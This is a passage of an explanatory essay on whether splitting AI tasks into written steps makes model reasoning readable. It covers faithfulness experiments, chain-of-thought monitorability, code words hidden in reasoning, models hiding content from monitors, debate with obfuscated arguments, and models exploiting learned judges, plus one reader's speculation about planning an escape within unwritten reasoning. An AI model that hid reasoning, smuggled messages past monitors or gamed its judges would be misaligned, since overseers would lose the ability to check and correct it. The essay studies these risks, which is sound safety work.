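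Splitting a task into separate calls does reduce the unreadable state carried between steps. Within one call, a transformer can look back at both earlier tokens and the activations it computed for them. A new call starts from text. If that text contains only the previous answer and the next subquestion, the new call won't have any conclusion the previous call left unwritten, unless it can work that conclusion out again.

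This works only if the parts exchange text. Some experimental models do *latent reasoning*, in which activations from one step go straight into the next without becoming words. Twelve such steps in the 100-layer model would have a depth of about 12 × 8,600 = 103,200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a system has a permanent memory made of activations. Each call can read the memory, process it further and write the result back, so the model's size no longer limits the depth. Even if a diagram of such a system showed twelve labelled modules, people would be unable to follow what passed between them.

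A leaf step, which is a subtask that the system doesn't split further, may also involve more thinking than it needs. The table assumes one inference per call, but a capable model could make several. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) observes that a model that takes two steps of reasoning for every one it writes could reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text. In the illustration, that would be 24 inferences with 12 written results. A model with Astra's abilities could do much more reasoning than a question like "Is this a randomised trial?" requires.

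One way to limit hidden reasoning is to give simple steps to weaker models. *Physics of Language Models* found that unwritten two-step reasoning only began to appear in its largest training runs, which trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text. Even then, adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the models' advantage over guessing. Small models may therefore hide less reasoning, but they may also do the steps badly.

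A reader of Ought's post argued more generally that systems with thousands of lines of human-written code, though made of readable parts, can fail in ways that are harder to predict than the failures of a network trained for a known purpose. The problem gets worse as systems grow. If the 10,101 workers in the thought experiment each wrote one answer and a person spent a minute on each, checking them all would take about 168 hours. Readable steps protect people only once someone reads them, though people could check a sample or look up the relevant steps after something went wrong.

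The second premise is therefore true of a system that replaces one large computation that has no written steps with small calls linked by short texts. The gain is smaller over a model that already writes out its reasoning, and it comes from not passing the model's unreadable internal state from one call to the next.

### Hidden reasoning and stored knowledge

When a task is split into twelve calls, every call still uses the same weights (unless the designer chooses different models), so every leaf step has access to everything the model learned in training. This is probably the most serious objection to the first two premises, because they are about computation, and a model can also leave out something it already knows.

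*Hidden reasoning* is what a model works out during a task without writing it down. *Stored knowledge* is what training has put into its weights. The models in the two-hop study had stored the invented facts but couldn't combine them without writing, so stored knowledge can exist without hidden reasoning. Opaque serial depth applies only to hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they calculate it, so a model can store any number of facts without increasing its opaque serial depth.

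Models store facts that they don't express. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having *hidden knowledge* when some function of its internals ranks possible answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In three language models, the internal method found more knowledge than every external method the researchers tried, with an average relative gap of 40%. Recalling a fact can be a very small task, so making the subtasks smaller would not obviously close this gap.

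Suppose one of the iron trials used placebo pills that accidentally contained iron, and the model learned this in training from an obscure letter to a journal. It now gets the paper, which doesn't mention the mistake, and has to say whether the risk of bias is acceptable. If it answers "yes" without mentioning the letter, there is no chain of reasoning to expose. Ought's procedure might still catch the problem, but only because someone thought to include a question about glaring critiques.

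Because the steps share weights, they can also make similar errors. A model that tends to play down the risks of supplements slightly could bias every answer in the same direction without any one answer looking unreasonable. As with ARC's sums of many small errors, the total is much further off when the errors don't cancel.

Ought replies that a partial reduction still helps. Stuhlmüller and Byun think the danger is greatest when models "can hide extensive knowledge from us", as if they had developed new branches of science that people can't follow, and less serious when models just know a few facts that people don't. They argue that limiting the computation and memory in each step lowers the risk.

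This reply answers the worry about hidden reasoning well. A system that has to pass its results along in short, readable texts would find it hard to develop a new science during a literature review without anyone being able to notice. But training is also an enormous calculation, and it doesn't pass through readable text. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their measure, since otherwise every model would count as extremely deep. If training had already put something like an unfamiliar theory of physics into the weights, a leaf step could use the theory without having to develop it.

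### What "less weight" can mean

The claim that decomposition puts less weight on elicitation makes most sense as a claim about how reliable elicitation has to be. Suppose a system makes n important inferences without writing them down, and elicitation uncovers a share e of them. It misses n(1 − e). If the owner can tolerate missing at most t on average, elicitation has to achieve

e ≥ 1 − t/n

If t is 1 and n is 12, elicitation must uncover 11 of the 12 inferences, or about 92%. If decomposition reduces n to 2, elicitation only has to uncover one of the two, or 50%. A method too unreliable to use by itself could then be useful, so decomposition would reduce how much elicitation has to achieve even though one inference remains hidden.

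The remaining inferences may well be harder to uncover than the others were, though the formula assumes they aren't. The steps people can't split are likely to include the ones they understand least, and stored facts nobody thinks to ask about remain hidden however many steps there are. In that case, going from twelve hidden items to two would reduce the number of problems without making the worst of them any easier.

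Decomposition also does not give a worst-case solution to ELK, which would have to work for whatever model a developer starts with. A leaf step may contain the kind of model that makes ELK hard. Ought itself describes a business adviser that imitates decisions people approve of in advance, but uses a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose between options that look equally good. People could read everything around that predictor and still not know why it ranked one option above another. For that choice, they would be in the same position as the owner of the SmartVault, and would need elicitation as much as they would without decomposition.

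## Whether written steps show the reasoning a model used

A system can write out steps that all make sense and still have reached its answer another way. If that happens often, the third premise in the argument for decomposition is false, because the written steps don't show the reasoning the system used.

Written reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. A faithful step can still be wrong, as when a model misreads a trial, writes down the misreading and bases its verdict on it, but a reader can then find the mistake. If the model instead guesses the right verdict and makes up a justification afterward, the written reasoning doesn't show where the verdict came from.

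Reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways, which call for different tests:

| Failure | Invented example from a review of iron trials | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use a step it wrote | It decides at once that the risk of bias is acceptable, then adds a paragraph about placebos | Delete or alter the step and see whether the answer stays the same |
| The model doesn't write a step it used | It approves a trial because the user hopes the tablets work, but mentions only the trial's size | Remove the suspected influence and see whether the answer changes |
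| A written step carries a hidden message | It writes "sound" for trials that a later call should favour, and "solid" for the rest | Reword the step without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes |

A record can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a later call relies on the code word, deleting the sentence that contains it changes the answer, so the sentence looks faithful under the deletion test. People can only test for an influence by removing it if they already suspect it.

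### Anthropic's experiment with subquestions

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether decomposition makes reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a language model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered in three ways:

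- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in a single text, then chooses an answer.
- **Subquestions in one context.** (A context is the text a model has in front of it when it writes.) The model asks itself when The Shins formed, answers 1996, asks when Paramore formed, answers 2004, and then chooses "Yes". The original question stays in view throughout.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts.** One call writes a list of subquestions, and a fresh call answers each of them without seeing anything else. The answers go back to the model, which can fill them into later subquestions or drop some, until it has what it needs. A final call then sees the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

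To look for unused steps, the researchers cut the reasoning short at each point and made the model answer straight away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model already gives its eventual answer 80% of the time with no reasoning, 90% with half of it and 100% with all of it. It falls short by 20, 10 and 0 points, and the average shortfall over the whole length is

½ × (20 + 10)/2 + ½ × (10 + 0)/2 = 10

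A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning. In another test, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite everything after it, then counted how often the final answer changed.

Researchers tested for influences missing from the written reasoning by adding a hint, in which the user said they thought a particular answer was correct. The suggested answer was always wrong. The researchers never saw the model mention the hint in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy suggested that something outside the written steps had affected the answer.

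| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with no hint | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Score for cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost to the user's hint | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts did best on all three measures of faithfulness but improved accuracy less than a chain of thought did. With worked examples and no written reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of questions correctly. A chain of thought raised that by 6.3 percentage points, and separate contexts raised it by 2.1.

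The results in the middle column are mixed. Compared with ordinary chain of thought, writing subquestions in one context made the model much more sensitive to mistakes in its steps, but also more easily misled by the user's hint. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank this method as the more faithful of the two by averaging their measures with equal weight, and a different weighting could reverse the order. Oddly, the hint lowered the model's score by only 16.6 points when the model wrote no reasoning. Perhaps, when it did write reasoning, the model produced arguments for the user's answer and then followed them.

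A second kind of hint, in which the correct choice in the worked examples was always "A", changed accuracy by less than 3 points for each of the three methods. So only one kind of hint showed an advantage for separate contexts over the other two methods.

All of these measures are indirect, because the researchers could not observe the model's real reasoning. A changed answer shows that a step had an effect, but not that the written steps include all of the reasoning. A model that noticed an inserted mistake and recovered from it would appear to have ignored its written reasoning. None of the tests was designed to find hidden messages. The study also used only one model, which is very weak by today's standards, so it is better evidence about why separate contexts help than about how much they would help now.

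### What a separate context keeps out

They help because the call that answers "When was Paramore formed?" doesn't include the user's opinion, so the opinion can't affect the date. In the iron example, suppose the person mentions that they have already bought the tablets. The call that checks whether a trial was randomised includes the paper and the question, but not the information about the purchase.

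Two parts of the system do receive the hint. The call that writes the subquestions could make most of them about benefits, and the final call could give more weight to the favourable trials. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected that the final call could ignore answers that didn't fit its bias, though they thought this would do less harm than bias in the reasoning itself. They also noticed that the answers sometimes supported more than one choice, and the model then picked one without explaining why. Bias in these two calls may account for much of the 9.2-point drop that the hint still caused, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

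The wording of a subquestion can also pass on a bias. In "Is this rigorous trial's risk of bias acceptable?", the word "rigorous" conveys an opinion about the trial. Whatever the model learned in training is also present in every context.

Isolation also keeps out useful information. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, got no answer, and repeated them instead of rewording them. This probably explains some of the lost accuracy. The trade-off is hard to avoid because withholding a sentence from a call removes any useful information in it along with any bias it might introduce.

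### Watching chains of thought

Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations described reading these chains for signs of misbehaviour as a promising but imperfect and fragile safety method.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability requires less of the written reasoning than faithfulness does. A monitor looking for sabotage may need only one incriminating sentence, whereas someone relying on decomposition needs the considerations that decided each verdict. But monitorability also requires a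 monitor good enough to notice the evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold, and the last can fail if the monitor is weak or colludes with the model, even when the text reveals everything.

So a high monitorability score only modestly supports the third premise. A low score is more direct evidence against it, because if a model misbehaves and its chain of thought doesn't show the misbehaviour, the text leaves out part of what produced it.

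In late 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* added another encouraging result in March 2026. OpenAI gave 13 models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and their reasoning often mentioned the failure without correcting it. Models with so little control over their reasoning would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

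Control got worse as the models reasoned for longer. It also got worse with more reinforcement learning, falling more than tenfold in one small model. OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

In November, however, Pachocki and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This doesn't strictly contradict the March result, since the effect may depend on the kind of training, but it means that more training can't be relied on to weaken control. AISI found in December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the models still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, and the result applies only to models explicitly told to do it. AISI gave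 no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

The most direct bad news is about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, whose model card reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. According to the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card explains that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra scored lower than its predecessor at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone don't explain the difference.

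The length of written reasoning is a poor check of whether it shows the reasoning a model used. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that can run through the same layers several times before writing each token. Doubling the number of loops from four to eight left the amount of written reasoning about the same on most tasks. Where the amount did change, the change did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability.

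Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and this was not intentional. That is plausible, because models that are better at predicting text can also do more without writing. draganover (2026) collects evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, where *perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki and colleagues call both the ability to work without writing and control over the chain of thought "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but conclude from them together that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

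AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. AISI's December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of this erosion was happening faster than AISI had expected.

### When a model no longer needs the steps

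Reasoning too long for one forward pass has to leave some trace in the text. This used to be a good reason to trust written reasoning on hard problems, but it gets weaker as models become able to solve harder problems without writing out steps.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure how much weaker a model is without a chain of thought (CoT). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5's estimated horizon was 3 minutes. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

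The estimate for Astra is rough because many of the tests were too easy for it. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of problems. The raw data gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. One reader objected that nothing in the data supported this assumption. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudokus, of which it solved 31%, so success on a two-day task without any notes would be very surprising. That seems reasonable, but the 19-minute estimate still depends partly on a guess.

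The horizon gives a rough idea of how often reasoning has to surface. If a task takes a person six hours and a model can do h minutes' worth of it between written results, the task needs at least 360/h stretches of unwritten work:

| Unwritten work per stretch | Stretches in a six-hour task |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 12 |

By this estimate, a reader could count on only a tenth as many written results from Astra as from GPT-5.5. But if errors were independent, a model that succeeds half the time on each stretch would get twelve in a row right only once in about 4,000 attempts. A system that has to be reliable would need shorter stretches, and at an 80% success rate, Astra's estimated horizon is only about a minute and a half.

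For a system that breaks tasks into steps, the single step matters more than the six-hour task. Judging a trial's risk of bias might take a person ten minutes. GPT-5.5 would probably have had to write out some of its reasoning to do this well, but Astra may not need to. If Astra explains its answer, the explanation could be the reasoning it used, or Astra could have written it after already reaching a verdict.

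Astra's explanations may still be faithful, just as a student who can do long division mentally may still work honestly on paper. But people can no longer assume that Astra needed the written steps, so they need other evidence that it used them.

Readers who discussed the estimate disagreed about how much harmful reasoning a model could do in one unwritten stretch. One thought a few minutes would be plenty for a model to consider whether it wanted to escape and which harmless-looking actions would let it investigate. Another thought even an hour was too little for serious long-term planning, at least against competent monitoring, but found the trend extremely concerning.

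### Smaller steps, and steps the system can't skip

A defender of decomposition can reply that developers choose the size of the steps. If a model can do ten minutes of work without writing anything down, developers can give it questions that take ten seconds, such as whether the trial had a placebo group or how many people dropped out. The model could still do more thinking in each call than the question needs, but only its short answer would go on to the next call.

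Splitting tasks into small steps works better for facts than for judgements, and it takes more computation and probably reduces accuracy. As models improve, developers have to split tasks more finely to keep the unwritten part of the reasoning small, but the models need less splitting to get the right answer. A developer who cares only about performance will therefore split tasks less.

Using less capable models eases the problem somewhat. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computation overall. They also found that asking a model follow-up questions made it easier to monitor.

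Developers can also make the system rely on the written steps by controlling what each part of it receives. In the question about the two bands, a simple program could replace the final call. It would compare the two years, 1996 and 2004, and output "Yes". Because the program would receive only those years, it would have to use the written answers, and the user's hint could not influence the comparison.

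Restricting the form of the answers also leaves little room for hidden messages. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A paragraph with 50 places where the model can choose between two synonyms could carry 50 bits without looking strange. A year between 1900 and 2026 is one of 127 values, so it can carry at most log₂ 127, or about 7, bits. If the model uses the year to send a message, it will usually have to give the wrong year, an error anyone can find by looking up the right one.

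But the program guarantees only that the system used "1996", not how the call that produced it reached that answer. Many tasks also end in a judgement that no simple program can make. A program can list the iron trials that passed every test, but a model or a person has to decide what they show together. If a model decides, the reasoning it writes can again differ from the reasoning it uses.

Training might help with those judgements. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's own output Y. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much reading C reduces a reader's uncertainty about Y:

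I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verdict before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty afterwards, both in bits. If a model approves half of all trials, H(Y) is 1 bit. Reasoning scores 1 if it always makes the verdict clear and 0 if it would fit either verdict equally well.

The training needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, one because it had learned to hide things from a monitor. All three became easier to monitor after the training.

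A model could earn the same reward by using a code. If it used an even number of words before every approval and an odd number otherwise, it would score the full bit, just as it would by giving its real reasons. ARC raised the same objection to rewarding a reporter for being useful. Some evidence suggests that the training didn't produce such a code. In models with undamaged chains of thought, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from it, which a code that only the model understood would not have helped them do.

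## Knowledge that decomposition may not reach

The fourth premise in the argument for decomposition is that decomposed systems can do the work competitively. Christiano and colleagues describe a situation in which this premise would be false even if decomposition otherwise went well.

### Gradient descent and science

They return to the operator who runs the vault by hand and labels the training data. That operator can't report tricks based on physics that nobody knows, so they suppose that AI assistants teach the operator more. Developers might train the assistants by iterated amplification, or by *debate*, in which two AI models argue over an answer and a person judges between them. Both methods split a task until people can judge the smallest parts. Christiano and colleagues think either could fail, but assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and explain what they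 find as well as they can. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The predictor gets its knowledge by gradient descent, which makes whatever changes to the weights improve the forecasts, whether or not anyone could understand them.
2. People and their assistants learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments, and they adopt only changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science".
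3. There is no particular reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge.
4. Assistants that could explain everything the predictor knows might therefore take much more computation to train than the predictor did.
5. A developer who can't afford that much has to stop earlier, when the predictor still uses some knowledge that the operator lacks.

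A reporter trained on this operator's answers can simulate the best-informed person the budget allows. Its answers look right to everyone during training. If the vault's AI later finds a trick that person wouldn't understand, the reporter still answers that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape into which a protein folds. They say that a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily cost much more to train than a more powerful version of AlphaFold. In that case, the best way to do biology might be to train large networks, and people might understand nothing about them except that they predict well.

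Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. They don't see how to argue that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can with similar resources, but somebody might yet show it.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) expect AI's advantage over people to come more from facts it has learned than from faster calculation. They doubt that any computer will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast method. If AlphaFold seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that nature produces. Decomposition is less suited to this kind of knowledge, because a system could write down the steps of a long calculation, but a pattern absorbed from millions of examples may not have steps to write down.

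### Too expensive or impossible

The LessWrong post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (IDA is iterated amplification) points out that this objection is only about cost. It tells a comic story about a man whose cheap smart vault held a photo in front of the camera while his diamond disappeared. His friends had warned him not to trust it, but he had told them they were wasting their money by paying five times as much for a vault based on debate. The post also suggests using debate to choose the vault's actions, which would leave no opaque planner to question afterwards.

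This reply works for one rich man with one diamond. But the post accepts that cost could matter a lot to companies racing to build powerful AI. The factor of five is also made up. Suppose an ordinary predictor costs $10 million to train. If an equally good decomposed system costs $50 million, a law or an agreement between developers could make everyone pay the difference. If it costs $10 trillion, nobody could afford it, even though the decomposition exists.

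A task that can't be decomposed at all would be a different problem, because no budget would help. Decomposition needs a series of steps in concepts people understand, and for some predictions no such series may exist. A neural network's whole calculation can be split into small operations that anyone with a calculator can check, such as 0.31 × −1.7 = −0.527, but those steps mean nothing to the person checking them.

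The comparison with protein folding supports only the claim that explanations may take too much time and computing power, since scientists with enough of both might be able to explain every fold. Christiano and colleagues need a further step to argue that human concepts could fail altogether, and they make it in their response to a method called *imitative generalisation*.

### Letting gradient descent choose what people believe

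If gradient descent finds useful knowledge more cheaply than science does, people could use something like it to improve their own picture of the world. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains the method with photos of dogs. The people labelling the photos don't know the breeds. In the training photos, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new photos some are on grass. Two rules fit the training photos equally well:

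- A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
- If the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, the dog is a husky.

An ordinary network might learn either one. A person who read both would find the first much more believable, and the method makes use of that. It searches for a set of instructions z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions z. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability a person assigns to the correct label yᵢ for photo xᵢ when following those instructions. Asking people about every candidate would take too long, so both numbers come from models trained to imitate their judgements. If the two rules predict the training labels equally well but people find the first 1,000 times more plausible, the first scores higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

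People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and a final model learns from those labels. The model still learns from data, but people's judgment of what is plausible determines how it generalizes to huskies on grass. In the vault example, z would be a better account of how the world works, which the operator would use to run the vault and to answer the training questions.

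The main difficulty is finding a form for z that people can read and that can hold everything a network could learn. Written as plain text, z may be far too long. A blind person classifying dogs from written instructions would have to calculate the edges in each photo pixel by pixel, and it is even less clear how to write instructions for predicting protein folding.

z could also be a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The blind person could then work from the notes on the active parts. But notes can be wrong without making the predictions worse. If the search labels a snow detector "husky", the network still classifies the training photos correctly. A person has to notice that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to the supposed husky detector's response. The post describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal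 than an algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues argue that even if all these difficulties were overcome, ontology mismatch could remain a problem. The hope is that the search will add something to people's picture of the world, such as an account of how transistors fail, and keep familiar things like diamonds and robbers. But the picture that predicts best might contain no diamonds or robbers. An operator who adopted it could predict the video very well without knowing how to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

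They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the program and a way to watch it run. Working out its rules might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but finding the parts that correspond to people and chairs might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it.

However, Christiano and colleagues want to explain *how* people would recognise the right match between their own concepts and those of any given model, and they can't. Finding that match is the ELK problem again. So where human concepts are inadequate, a decomposed system can use the model's better picture of the world only if elicitation connects that picture to something people care about.

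### Flaws that nobody can find

So far we have assumed that the assistants are honest. Debate is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for computer code. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function gives the wrong result. The first model traces through the function, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

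This form of decomposition follows only the disputed branch, so it could cover arguments much too long for anyone to read. Such arguments may be common. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short when an AI judges each step can become impossibly long when every step has to be simple enough for a person. For example, if the number of human-sized steps grew as the cube of the number of AI-sized steps, an argument with 1,000 AI-sized steps would need a billion human-sized ones.

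But following one branch works only if the honest debater can tell which branch contains the mistake. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know there is a mistake and neither can find it. Suppose a number x is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't. The dishonest debater then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. The opponent would have to find the factor to know which one, and nobody has a practical way to do that for large enough numbers.

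The opponent therefore has to guess a range. The dishonest debater splits that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. After six rounds, the opponent has a one in a million chance of having chosen the range with the false claim every time. In almost every debate, the judge examines one small claim, finds it true, and awards the win to the dishonest debater.

In this example the opponent could explain the quick test to the judge instead, but such a convenient proof won't always exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, and that amplification has the same problem. A decomposed system can therefore reach a false conclusion that no feasible amount of checking would expose, even when people can check each of its steps.

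### A debate that rewards admitting uncertainty

As a remedy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The prover splits that subclaim next. In the last round, a person's judgement settles the bet.

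The estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the factor is will usually pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, or about 1 after the next split. The prover gets very little reward from such small errors. It also usually misses the reward offered at the start of the debate, because that reward depends on the estimator's rating of the main claim, which the estimator has rated as probably false.

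An honest prover wins if two assumptions hold. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in how it defined stability. A version from July 2026 corrects it.)

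*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that makes the role of stability easier to see. Suppose the question is whether most of the 99 papers on a topic support some claim, and a debater says 66 do. If at most 49 actually do, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a 26% chance of finding an error. Now suppose the debater says 50 do. One mistaken paper would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time.

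These two arguments have a ρ of about 4 and of 50. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent either picks a subclaim to pursue or shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case the debater who made it loses. If an argument has d levels, each debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. The difference grows quickly with depth:

| | 66 of 99 papers | 50 of 99 papers |
|---|---|---|
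| Chance of catching a lie in one debate, with three levels | 1 in 64 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Chance in 300 debates | 99% | 0.2% |

Checking every branch would mean judging 99³, or nearly a million, small claims. For stable arguments, then, decomposition can take far fewer checks than it appears to. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer than about ρᵈ checks if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns a verdict on each question, so fragile arguments take many checks whatever the rules of the debate.

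A review of iron trials can be fairly stable, since one bad trial out of 30 seldom changes the conclusion. An argument that a plan contains no tampering is more like the 50 papers, because a single overlooked trick makes its conclusion false. Both protocols reject fragile arguments. This is safe, because a dishonest debater gains nothing by making one, but the system also loses any true conclusions it can reach only through a fragile argument.

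The assumption that the prover can answer every subclaim also excludes some knowledge. A model that predicts a protein's shape from patterns in data may be right but have no argument that breaks down into facts a person can judge. The judge could not distinguish it from a model that was bluffing.

The theorems also describe how well each side *could* play, and training may not get there. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long passages of text. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information instead of learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how models learn. But their models had only about a billion weights, which may be too few to split a question sensibly, so this is weak evidence about debate between strong models. In *When does debate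 help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in experiments with code, logic and maths that a weaker model judged a stronger one better with debate than with a single adviser, provided that the judge was capable enough.

Mistaken judges could be a bigger problem. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that never see the true answers and have to learn what convinces the judge. They prove that in some cases, if the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, they make a number proportional to d × k with a judge who gets k verdicts wrong. When a model learns from ordinary labels, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes in the long run.

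### How the race has gone

Ought described process-based and outcome-based systems as being in a race where whichever side took the lead might keep it. Outcome-based systems could stay ahead because of the gains from tuning all their parts together. A process-based system might protect itself if one part had to justify every proposed change and another rejected changes that made a component's purpose less clear. Ought thought the process-based system's stability was more precarious. In 2022 it judged that process-based systems were ahead because most software used little machine learning, though networks trained end to end had already replaced more structured systems in vision and language.

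Rewarding outcomes has since worked very well for training reasoning models. An influential example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, an early version called R1-Zero learned without human examples of reasoning. Its rewards came from simple rules that checked, for example, whether the final answer matched the known one or the code ran correctly, and whether the output had the right format.

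DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual steps, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains why DeepSeek gave up. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is correct. When another model does the judging, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The first two problems apply to any attempt at decomposition, whatever the training method.

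The third reverses Ought's worry about systems that game measures of success. In maths, a program that compares two numbers is very hard to game, while a learned judge of steps is much easier to game. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which rewards for outcomes are reliable if the checker is, but don't show which steps helped. Ought had in mind people understanding each step, not a learned score. But people can't read every step that a model writes during training, so in practice a model has to judge the steps for them.

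Making a model's reasoning readable can also reduce its performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek therefore gave the finished model examples of readable reasoning and an extra reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, which DeepSeek accepted because the loss was small and users wanted text they could read. A larger loss would be harder to justify to anyone who cared only about performance.

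Training on outcomes can even improve a model's ability to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also got better at finding the first wrong step, including in tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions. For three models, average accuracy on the agent tasks rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller than in maths, because an agent often fails by leaving something out, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

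The results in chess were less encouraging. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found that outcome-only training made four models better at predicting the right answer but substantially worse at reasoning. The models' estimates of the chances of winning became less accurate, and they contradicted themselves more often. The proposed remedy is to reward intermediate claims as well, which works in chess because a computer can check them.

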